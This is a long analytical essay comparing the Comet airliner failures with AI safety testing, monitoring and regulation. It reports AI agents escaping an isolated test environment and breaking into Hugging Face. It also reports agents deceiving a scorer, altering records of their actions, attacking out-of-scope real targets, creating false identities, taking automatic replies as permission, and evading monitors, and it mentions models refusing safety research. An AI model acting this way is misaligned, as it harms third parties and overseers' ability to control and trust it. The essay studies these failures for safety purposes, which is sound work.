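|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 44% | 89% |
| 3 | 30% | 96% |
| 6 | 9% | 99.9% |

Yudkowsky's pessimism fits the middle column. Someone who expects several monitors to watch the same AI system, any of which could raise the alarm, would use the right column. Its figures are only as reliable as the assumption that the monitors fail independently. De Havilland ran a static test, a window panel test and a repeated loading test, but it interpreted all three using the same belief about strength and fatigue, so they were much closer to one safeguard than to three. If every monitor of an AI system assumes that the system isn't trying to evade it, adding more monitors cannot reduce the risk below the chance that this assumption is false.

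Shlegeris also questioned whether two dozen conditions would change at once. He would not expect this if capabilities grow gradually, because such abrupt changes are rare in machine learning. Yudkowsky invented his figures for illustration, so they can't establish who is right, but they show what his critics would have to dispute.

### Gradual progress and slow adoption

According to *The Problem*, systems with human-level generality will probably lead quickly to superintelligence. A commenter objected to the essay's claim that AI vastly outstrips people almost as soon as it can do a task at all, and listed chess, mathematics, essay writing and programming as exceptions. Someone who had worked on the essay conceded that the wording was hyperbolic.

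The critic argued that AI systems might stay about as good as people at software and research for several years, and that they could help with safety work during that time. If this window lasted three years, the critic would consider an AI takeover about three times less likely. MIRI's contributor replied that plans for using the window depend on guesses about its shape, and that people are too confident in those guesses.

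Extra time helps only if people use it to find the right fault. Fifteen months passed between the first British draft requiring repeated pressure tests and the crash near Elba. De Havilland spent part of that time on the 18,000-cycle test, which made the company more confident.

Flight testing is a better example of gradual progress. Michael O'Connor, a former US Air Force flight test engineer, argued in the defence publication Breaking Defense that people who test AI could learn from the long and often lethal history of flight testing. Test pilots usually approach a new speed or altitude in small steps, compare measurements with predictions after each one, and stop when the two diverge. This works when the dangerous quantity changes smoothly and testers are measuring it. The Comet's test pilots flew it to its full altitude without trouble because fatigue depended on the number of flights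 as well as the altitude.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a different reason to expect time to correct mistakes. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and the spread of those products through society. They accept that methods may improve suddenly, but they expect benefits and harms to come mainly from use, which spreads over decades because firms have to reorganise, regulators intervene, and mistakes cost money.

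Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess in hours, with self-driving cars. Both improve by practising and learning from the results, but the cars have taken more than twenty years because safety limited how far developers could expand the trials at each stage. They also found about 50 uses of computer predictions to make decisions about people, most of which relied on statistical methods that were decades old. They add that Waymo, which they regard as the most cautious of four self-driving companies, outlasted Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit.

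Slow adoption is a good answer to the fear that society will hand over hospitals or power stations to AI before anyone has learned how a new model fails. It also limited the harm from the Comet, which crashed while only a small number were in service. It protects people less well against a failure inside an AI company, where staff can put a new model to work long before a hospital approves it. Yudkowsky's scenario, in which a system breaks into other computers, doesn't require anyone to adopt the system. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such an escape as a separate problem of misalignment, and they leave military AI out of their analysis.

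The two sides also want to intervene at different points. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a sufficiently capable system will gain power, so they think everything depends on its aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would limit the power of capable systems, using audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and the security principle that a program should have access only to what its task requires. For them, an unexpected fault in a model's aims matters less, because the model should not be able to do much harm. But it is unclear whether these limits would hold against a system that is good at getting round them, since they would not have been tested on one.

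### How AI systems differ from aircraft

Unlike an aluminium cabin, an AI system may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Of the differences between the two cases, this possible one weakens the comparison with the Comet most. A commenter on *The Problem* explained it using cars and satellites. Crash tests are good evidence about a new car because the cars on the road are nearly exact copies of the ones that crashed. A satellite is harder to test, since no vacuum chamber on Earth removes gravity or reproduces years in orbit. A superintelligent AI would be like a satellite with one set of software for testing and another for launch, because the AI could tell whether a chance to take over was real.

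Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests of a model and sees no harmful act. If the tests resemble real use, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of harmful acts is below 3 ÷ 3,000, or one in a thousand. But suppose the model would do harm only when it believed the situation was real, and it mistakes one test in a hundred for a real situation. Then about 30 of the tests could elicit harm, and the limit on the rate of harm in real situations rises to 3 ÷ 30, or one in ten. If the model recognises every test, running more of them does not help.

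Researchers could instead build false opportunities convincing enough to fool a system, and Shlegeris notes that they can practise on weaker systems first. The commenter doubted that anyone could fool a superintelligence this way. De Havilland's problem was easier, because the company had applied the overload itself and could have tested another specimen without it.

Aircraft engineers also understood the parts they worked with. In the 1950s they could calculate the stress in a plain tube, measure the stress near a window, and find how many cycles a sheet of alloy survived at a given load. They made their mistakes in combining this knowledge. Developers grow an AI model by training it, and nobody can yet work out most of its behaviour from its internal numbers, so developers have no equivalent of the stress formula to show which change in capability will matter. They also lack a measure like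 working pressure, which anyone could compare between the Comet and other airliners. Developers cannot tell from a higher benchmark score which of their safety methods are being used outside the range in which they were tested.

Joshua Achiam, who later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote in 2021 that the best safety practices of other engineering professions would be enough. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, a reply to Achiam, says that almost nobody in alignment regards writing a specification as the most important task. Airliner designers can specify that a cabin must hold a certain pressure for 10,000 flights, then test whether it does. Developers can write similar requirements for some aspects of an AI system, such as which files it may open, but specifying good aims in a testable form is much harder.

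The failures also differ in size. Each Comet crash killed the people on board, and the airline could then ground the fleet. Yudkowsky's argument depends on a failure that kills everyone or leaves nobody able to intervene. If the first serious failures of more capable systems are smaller, developers will be in a position more like de Havilland's, with a chance to investigate.

Variation between aircraft also helped. The weakest Comet cabins failed first, so two crashes warned everyone about the rest of the fleet. Copies of an AI model are identical, so they all share any flaw from the start. But they meet different users and tasks, and an unusual situation may expose the flaw in one copy before the others encounter anything similar. A flaw that every copy would reveal in the same circumstances, such as a real chance to escape control, would give less warning.

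Copying also gives AI developers advantages that the RAE lacked. They can test the exact model they intend to release. They can run thousands of trials at once, while the RAE took weeks to put one cabin through about 1,800 simulated flights. After a failure, they can often return the model to the same starting point and change one thing at a time, and they may have a complete record of what it did. The navy had to search the seabed for months to learn where G-ALYP's cabin had split. These advantages are greatest for failures that a model doesn't try to hide.

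### The 2 P test and its AI counterpart

Red-teaming, in which testers try hard to provoke a model into harmful behaviour before its release, is the nearest practice in AI to de Havilland's test at twice the working pressure. A model that resists a few weeks of determined attack has shown a kind of strength, but ordinary use involves far more attempts. Testers could miss a fault that appears once in a million conversations, and it could still turn up every day among millions of users.

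AI models do not wear out as the Comet's metal did. Each load weakens a metal part a little, but a model's stored numbers do not change with use unless the developer trains it further. The closest parallel to fatigue occurs within a single long conversation. An early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, behaved erratically in long exchanges. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that its developers had not anticipated conversations of more than a handful of turns. The load built up with each turn but returned to zero when the user started a new conversation.

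The overload also gave de Havilland's test section a treatment that no passenger aircraft received. Developers can do something similar by training a model on the same kinds of question that they later use to test it. The resulting score may be a poor guide to how the model handles other kinds of question. Unlike de Havilland, though, an AI company releases the model that had the extra treatment, so users benefit if the training made it safer. The Comet's passengers flew in cabins that had never had the overload. Keeping some tests out of training serves the same purpose as the 1956 British rule that makers must use a fresh cabin for the fatigue test.

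### Unrepresentative tests

The front section De Havilland tested lacked some of the structure and loads of a complete aircraft. Similarly, a model that answers questions in a test may face very different conditions when a company gives it tools, a memory and permission to act for hours. The tested model can be an exact copy of the one the company deploys, so the difference is usually in the conditions.

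The closest match to the 1953 test is a tool that Epic, an American supplier of hospital software, built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to the essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the tool seemed accurate in the company's own checks but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. This predicted sepsis well in the old records because doctors had prescribed the drugs to treat sepsis they had already spotted, but a tool meant to warn doctors before they spotted it would not have that information.

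Epic's test, like de Havilland's, included something that was missing in service and made the result look better than it was. The problem was also familiar, since statisticians have long warned against using information from the future to make predictions. But the sepsis tool did not involve a jump to a stronger kind of AI. The case supports the general claim that tests can mislead, which is weaker than the claim that more capable systems will defeat them.

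### Returning to service without the cause

After the crash near Elba, the Comets went back into service with about fifty modifications, according to UNC Charlotte's *Comet Jet Aircraft Crashes*, though nobody yet knew what had caused it. An AI developer does much the same when it trains a model to avoid a bad behaviour, adds a filter and releases the model again without knowing why the behaviour arose. Yudkowsky expects some problems to come back after a first patch suppresses them. If the patch only makes the behaviour rarer or harder to see, the developer may then build a more capable model with the same fault.

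The Abell Committee had little wreckage to examine, an excuse that AI developers often lack. A developer with full records of an incident can replay it, remove one suspected cause at a time and check whether the behaviour stops. But a replay covers only the conditions in the record. De Havilland could have repaired a burst window corner perfectly and still had dozens of others under the same stress, which is why Professor Murphy advised lowering the stress throughout the cabin. Nobody yet knows of an equivalent general remedy for an AI model.

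## Have more capable AI systems failed in new ways?

Two of Yudkowsky's premises can be checked by observation: that stronger AI systems work in a different operating regime, and that some failures appear only there. By December 2026, AI companies and government testers had published detailed accounts of failures in several generations of models. For each failure, we can ask whether anyone predicted it and whether weaker models had already shown it.

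### Do capabilities jump?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected dozens of tasks on which small language models did no better than chance and larger ones did well. The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, but scores rose sharply in the version with 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. If abilities appear this way, nobody can predict them by extrapolating from smaller models.

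Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps came mostly from the scoring. More than 92 per cent of the claimed cases in one large collection of tests used one of two all-or-nothing measures. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits it got wrong, the improvement was smooth. If a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, and the task has n independent steps, then

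chance of completing the task = pⁿ

| Chance of getting each step right | Ten-step task | Fifty-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

When an AI system goes from 90 to 99 per cent reliability per step, it goes from almost never completing a fifty-step task to completing it more often than not. A developer who measured reliability per step would have expected this. But the change still affects anyone who depends on the whole task, and many of the failures people fear from AI, such as breaking into a well-defended network, take many steps.

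Recent results show both patterns. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. In September 2026, it estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship, scored 167 thirteen months later, which is close to that trend.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that newer models did abruptly better on one task. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would break into it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports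 that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12.

An error in AISI's setup helped the Astra models by letting them start further inside the network than the researchers intended, and nobody was defending the network. Even so, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. The success rate doesn't show some gradual progress. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Measuring how far Sol got before failing might have made the step look smaller, but AISI's specialists had watched earlier models improve and still misjudged when it would come.

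### Reward hacking before it was dangerous

Most of the recent failures involve reward hacking, which is scoring well in ways the developers did not intend. Douglas Lenat described a case in the early 1980s involving his program Eurisko, which created rules of thumb and rated them by the value of the discoveries they led to. One rule reached almost the highest possible rating, and Lenat eventually found that it was listing itself as a discoverer of other rules' findings.

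In 2016 OpenAI described an agent, a program that acts on its own, that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. That year Amodei, Olah and colleagues predicted in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that agents would be more likely to find a workable hack for scoring well without doing the intended task as they became more complex and had more strategies open to them.

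Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this by training agents of different capability on deliberately flawed scores. The more capable agents often got higher scores while doing worse at what the score was meant to measure. In some settings the change was abrupt. A traffic controller rewarded for average speed learned, once its network was large enough, to stop cars from joining the motorway. This raised its score because the cars stuck on the slip road lowered the average less than slowing everyone else would have. A developer who had tested only smaller controllers would have thought the score was sound. This is the pattern premise 3 describes, though in a toy setting.

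The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports how often models cheated in AISI's cybersecurity tests, which had clear rules. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1 per cent and its Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8. The rate didn't rise across OpenAI's three models, but it counts a copied answer the same as a break-in, so it could stay level while the worst cases got much worse.

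### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on difficult cybersecurity tasks. Each agent had to exploit a weakness in a given program and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. To see what the models could do, it had left off many of the safeguards it puts on released products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents used an internal software service as a message board, got onto the internet through it, and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. An unreleased research model drove most of this, and some agents running GPT-5.6 Sol took part.

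OpenAI let three outside investigators work at its offices for a total of six days. Two came from METR, which measures what AI agents can do, and the third came from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that about 700 joined the attack. More than nine in ten of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing joined quickly, although many wrote in their reasoning that it was outside their task and wrong. A few agents refused.

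The tasks were part of the cause. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some may have had no solution. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the set but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden codes without solving the tasks. They wrongly believed that OpenAI's automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes, so they set out to deceive it. The attack gained them nothing.

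The two accounts differ on the motive. OpenAI says a main motive was to find solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think most attackers wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that already had them.

People had predicted the separate parts of this, but few expected the combination. Reward hacking was decades old, and a 2025 paper on shared weaknesses in safety methods had listed collusion between AI systems as a way several of those methods could fail. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she had been very wrong about five things, including the number of agents, how much they communicated, and their efforts to falsify records of their own actions. She had assumed that a few agents escaped separately.

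The first signs had appeared two months earlier. According to OpenAI's timeline, on 12 May an agent left the first note asking other agents for help, and on 26 May an agent reached the internet. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that fed into the research model and found that probing of the surrounding systems and unauthorised communication had both become more common as training went on. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists the missed signals among the report's main findings.

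In early July heavy agent activity crashed the software service. The security team closed a known weakness and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board, and the tests resumed. The people in charge of the repair did not know what the board meant. By 8 July agents had set up another board. OpenAI had fixed the fault it could see but not the cause, much as BOAC did before the Comets returned to service.

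This was mainly a known mechanism in an unsuspected place. It was also partly a misleading test, because OpenAI had tested and validated the isolated environment, and the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about. The case only partly supports premise 3. The harmful version appeared with a highly persistent model, but milder forms had appeared earlier, during training, when a developer who understood them could have acted.

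Cotra draws a more alarming conclusion. Six months before the July incident, she writes, the typical reward hack was a single agent editing a test so that it would pass. She thinks the incident is more than half of the way from there to a full AI takeover, one that would begin with agents secretly gaining control of an AI company. The agents in July were trying to fool a scorer, and she worries that they could have used the same methods on human investigators. But she has no scale for measuring "more than half of the way", and she extrapolates from two cases, one of them an unusual test with safeguards missing.

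A reader of her post suggested that the system was simply trying hard to complete its task, and that communicating and hiding information helped it do so. This explains much of the behavior, but it fits less well with the agents that volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own runs so that others could learn from the results. OpenAI suspects that the cooperation began as a side effect of training models to work in teams. If so, the agents carried a useful habit into a setting where their developers did not want it, and training them to stop at impossible tasks would remove one cause of the behavior but not this habit.

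### Attacks outside the permitted targets

AISI had its own incident on 28 July. It gave agents a cybersecurity challenge and live internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the limits of the test, some against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (about 3 per cent). The other models stayed within the limits in all 44 of their runs.

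Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that the agents' conduct surprised AISI, which accepted that its own test design had partly enabled it. OpenAI points out that AISI had not told the agents how they could use the internet, and AISI agrees that this may have contributed. In Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*, AISI says the evidence is mixed on whether the agents thought the targets were real, but calls the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new".

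In September, before the release of GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested for the same kind of conduct. The test ran entirely in a simulation, with the filters that block cyberattacks switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on software outside the permitted targets in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra created false identities to deceive software developers and posted comments disputing accurate security warnings. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed local systems were in scope, Astra attacked less often but still did so occasionally.

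Astra often asked for permission before acting, which the two older models never did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A tester who only counted these requests would have ranked Astra as the most careful of the three.

In this case a weaker model did show the failure, at a low rate. Sol's 6.3 per cent in September is close to its one run in 35 in July, although the two tests were different. GPT-5.5 showed no cases, but this does not prove that it never would, since a model that fails once in a hundred runs can easily show no failures in a modest number of runs. By September the mechanism was known and AISI knew where to look, so the result measured a rising trend and was hardly a surprise. AISI said that information from earlier incidents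 helps testers assess new models, but that finding failures with no precedent in earlier models remains an urgent and unsolved problem.

Such conduct also occurs outside these tests. METR's Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied their most capable internal models, documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says the incidents include invented results and attempts to hide what the agent had done.

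### When a model recognises the test

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They read a model's written reasoning in alignment tests over one OpenAI training run, and found that the share of tests in which the reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Models also took fewer covert actions when their reasoning treated the situation as a test, which is evidence that awareness of being tested changes their behaviour.

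Suppose a model acts covertly in 10 per cent of the situations it takes to be real and in 1 per cent of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 2 per cent of tests, testers will measure a rate of 9.8 per cent. If it recognises 20.6 per cent, they will measure 8.1 per cent, and if it recognises 90 per cent, 1.9 per cent. A developer comparing successive versions would see steady improvement, even though the model's conduct in real use had not changed. These rates are invented, but they show how test awareness could make a model look safer than it is, just as the overload applied to the Comet test specimen made it last longer than the cabins in service.

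The comparison is imperfect because evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents kept attacking after they had the answers because of what they believed about how the scorer worked. An agent that thinks a simulated network is a game may attack targets it would leave alone if it thought they were real. AISI names awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its Astra result, and that awareness could have biased the result in either direction.

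People had predicted the problem well before 2025. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an AI that behaves well while it is weak and being watched, and changes once it is strong. The 2 per cent at the start of the training run was a faint early form of this problem. Awareness of being tested does no harm by itself, but it could turn any other failure into the third kind of surprise, where a test conceals the fault. Removing the clues that reveal a test is hard. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent in an isolated test environment with countermeasures in place, and the agent still worked out which organisation was running it, inferred the identity of a human operator and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research activity.

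Evaluation awareness may help explain why OpenAI and AISI got conflicting results for Astra. OpenAI's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, calls Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many of the more serious warnings as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes another OpenAI result, in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. AISI found the opposite, with Astra attacking more than four times as often as Sol.

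A forum post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, argues that Astra may have recognised OpenAI's main test, which planted an easy illicit answer among very hard problems. After July, OpenAI also stepped up training against the conduct from the Hugging Face incident, so Astra may have learned to avoid that situation without learning to respect limits in general. Nobody has published a test that would distinguish between these explanations, and both sets of results could be accurate for their own conditions.

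### Failures that developers reduced

Several results suggest that failures do not simply get worse as models become more capable. Researchers at Apollo and OpenAI trained two OpenAI models to read and reason about rules against covert action before they acted. In tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in the smaller o4-mini. The researchers warned that evaluation awareness might explain part of the fall, since the trained models more often mentioned being tested.

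OpenAI also tested what its usual safeguards would have done in July. When it ran the cybersecurity tasks with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, the tendency to attack infrastructure dropped more than a hundredfold. The company thinks its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, though it made that estimate with the benefit of hindsight. OpenAI also used what it had learned from the incident to sharpen its monitoring for the review, so its success at finding that conduct is better evidence that it would catch a repeat than that it would catch something new.

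Monitoring may also become harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra models could evade these monitors when testers instructed them to, mostly on tasks that need little reasoning. The company found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning and still rates Astra less likely than Sol to break restrictions overall.

Some feared failures have not appeared when people looked for them. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in simulations of work at an AI company to check whether they would sabotage safety research, and confirmed no cases. Two of the Claude models often refused to help with the research, which is a problem but an easy one to notice. AISI cautions that its method could miss sabotage by a sophisticated model, which might act only when confident of success.

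In Anthropic's automated researcher study of August 2026, ten more failures responded to mitigation. Such results are evidence for the incremental approach, but they come from a selected group, since nobody can mitigate a failure before noticing it. They show that developers can often fix the failures they find. They don't show how many failures developers miss, which is the subject of AISI's remark about unprecedented failures.

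Trends also give some warning. The rising rates in OpenAI's training run preceded the July attack, and the change from Sol to Astra was in the same direction as the change from GPT-5.5 to Sol. By May 2026, AISI had reported that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every few months, faster than before. These trends showed the direction of change but not its timing, as AISI's forecast for Zero Energy shows. Before the test, nobody appears to have published a prediction of how often Astra would attack. A developer who acts on the direction alone has to accept delays that may prove unnecessary, as OpenAI roughly did when it paused some training after the incidents.

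### Whether safety methods fail together

Companies now describe their approach as defence in depth, meaning they use several safeguards so that each can catch what another misses. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examined whether these safeguards would fail independently.

They compared seven ways of training or designing a safe model against seven conditions that might make them fail. The table gives their judgements on two of those conditions: sudden or extreme gains in capability, and good behaviour in training that carries over wrongly to new situations.

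| Method | How it works | Defeated by a capability jump or extreme capability? | Defeated by wrong carry-over from training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate the model's answers | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | Another AI rates them, using written rules | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Two AIs argue before a human judge | Yes | Yes |
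| Representation engineering | Researchers adjust internal activity linked to ideas such as honesty | No | Yes |
| Iterated amplification | People split hard tasks into easy ones for weaker AIs, then train on the results | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but does not act | Unclear | No |

The first three methods are cheap and fit the way companies already train models, but they share almost every weakness on the list. For example, AI feedback has not been shown to work when the judge is much weaker than the model it judges, so a large jump between generations could leave a developer with no competent judge. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer weaknesses but are more expensive or perform worse, which gives competing companies a reason to avoid them.

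Dung and Mai suggest combining debate with representation engineering, because each works in most of the conditions where the other fails. According to their table, though, both can still fail if a system generalises wrongly from its training. This condition matters most for a jump in capability, because it concerns how the system behaves in situations its training never included.

Dung and Mai base these judgements on reasoning rather than experiments, and they call the work exploratory. Their text and table disagree in places; for example, they count capability as a weakness of Scientist AI in the text but leave it open in the table. They also leave out monitoring, isolation and safety tests, the safeguards companies rely on most when training has gone wrong.

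The Hugging Face incident offers a little evidence about those. OpenAI had the monitors but was not running them on these tests, so containment depended mostly on the isolated environment. Because layers were missing, the incident doesn't show how well several layers would have held. But the agents also found a way to make the record of their actions differ from what they had done. Wijk and colleagues saw this, always on a small scale, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. Once agents can alter the record, a monitor that reads only actions fails along with the isolation. The agents showed no sign of trying to alter their written reasoning, so a monitor that read it would probably still have worked in July.

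## Grounding, inquiry and certification in aviation, and their counterparts for AI

After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had to decide what to stop, who should investigate and when to start again. Aviation has established procedures for these decisions. Some existed when the Comets crashed, and others came later, usually after another accident.

### How one crash becomes general knowledge

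A British airliner could carry passengers only with a certificate of airworthiness. The Air Registration Board allowed the Comet's test flights on special certificates, and G-ALYP received a full one in March 1952, six weeks before it opened the jet service. The minister could ground the whole fleet by withdrawing these certificates. Regulators can still ground a fleet, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX for twenty months from March 2019.

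The board left most of the checking to De Havilland. The company's inspectors checked each aircraft and reported to the managing director, so that the production department could not overrule them. The board's staff checked that this system worked. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's report, the board had about 84 people on inspection duties. Someone suggested to the inquiry that the company's inspectors should answer directly to the board, or that the board should run a second set of inspectors. Lord Cohen rejected both ideas because he thought a manufacturer had to remain responsible for the quality of what it made.

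The inquiry sat for 22 days in October and November 1954. The maker, the airline, the pilots' association and the families of several of the dead all had lawyers there. Cohen and his three assessors went to Farnborough to see the rebuilt wreckage and the test tank, and all three signed his report. Italy had handed the Elba investigation to Britain but kept two representatives on it. The court also found faults unrelated to the crash. For example, the flight engineer's licence had expired a month before G-ALYP's last flight, and BOAC overhauled its licence renewal system.

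Cohen was asked, among other things, whether anyone's negligence had caused the accident. Modern investigators do not answer that question. They follow Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organisation first adopted the annex in 1951, and it now states that the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Courts can still decide who was at fault, but in separate proceedings, because people who fear punishment hide what they know. Knowing whether anyone was negligent also does little to show what needs repair, since Cohen blamed nobody even though the cabin had to be redesigned.

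The Comets carried no flight recorders. In 1954 David Warren, a chemist at the Aeronautical Research Laboratories in Melbourne who had been thinking about the Comet crashes, proposed a device that would record the crew's voices and survive an impact. Australia made cockpit recorders compulsory after an airliner crashed near Mackay in 1960, killing 29 people. If G-ALYP had carried a recorder and the navy had found it, it would probably have shown that the cabin suddenly lost pressure before there was any sign of fire, which the Abell Committee thought was the most likely cause of the crash.

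Confidential reporting came last. On 1 December 1974 a TWA Boeing 727 approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not receive the warning. In 1976 the United States set up a scheme that lets crews report such mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and passes on the lessons. A crew that reports promptly also gets some protection from penalties, unless it broke the rules deliberately.

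### The fall in the accident rate

BOAC's Comets had flown almost 25,000 hours when the airline grounded them in April 1954. At about 2.9 hours a flight, that is some 8,600 flights, of which three ended in a fatal break-up, or nearly 350 per million. In Boeing's statistics, American jet airliners had about 40 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959, when few jets were flying, fewer than 2 ten years later and about 0.1 by the 2010s. Accidents are now so few that the rate for a single year means little. The International Air Transport Association counted one fatal accident worldwide in 2023 and seven in 2024, when there were about 40 million flights, or 0.17 accidents per million. In 2025 the Air India crash alone killed about as many people as the seven accidents of 2024.

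Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, calculated a passenger's risk of death worldwide over longer periods:

| Years | Boardings per passenger death | Deaths per million boardings |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 | 2.9 |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 | 1.3 |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million | 0.77 |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 0.37 |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million | 0.13 |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million | 0.07 |

These figures are lower than fatal accident rates per flight, because a crash that half the passengers survive counts as half a crash. The risk fell by a factor of 39 in about fifty years, or roughly by half every decade.

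Nobody has worked out how much of this fall is due to certificates, inquiries and reporting. The steepest part, between 1959 and 1969, came before confidential reporting existed, and probably happened largely because crews and makers were getting used to jets. Better engines, weather radar and flight simulators also helped. But some safety equipment exists because of investigations. For example, the FAA ordered large airliners to carry ground proximity warnings within weeks of the 1974 crash in Virginia. Barnett found that the risk in the countries with the worst records was more than thirty times that in the countries with the best, although their airlines fly many of the same aircraft. That gap suggests institutions matter a good deal, but poorer countries also have worse airports and less money for training. Certificates, inquiries and reporting probably deserve a large share of the credit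 for the fall.

### Who can ground an AI model?

In 2026 AI companies mostly imposed their own pauses. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model learns from scored attempts. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold. Anthropic, whose models had broken into real organisations during tests, said on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused again. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

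These decisions were costly, and no law seems to have required them. But each company decided for itself whether it had a problem, how long to stop and when the problem was solved. OpenAI set the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, and it also decides what the model's successors have to pass.

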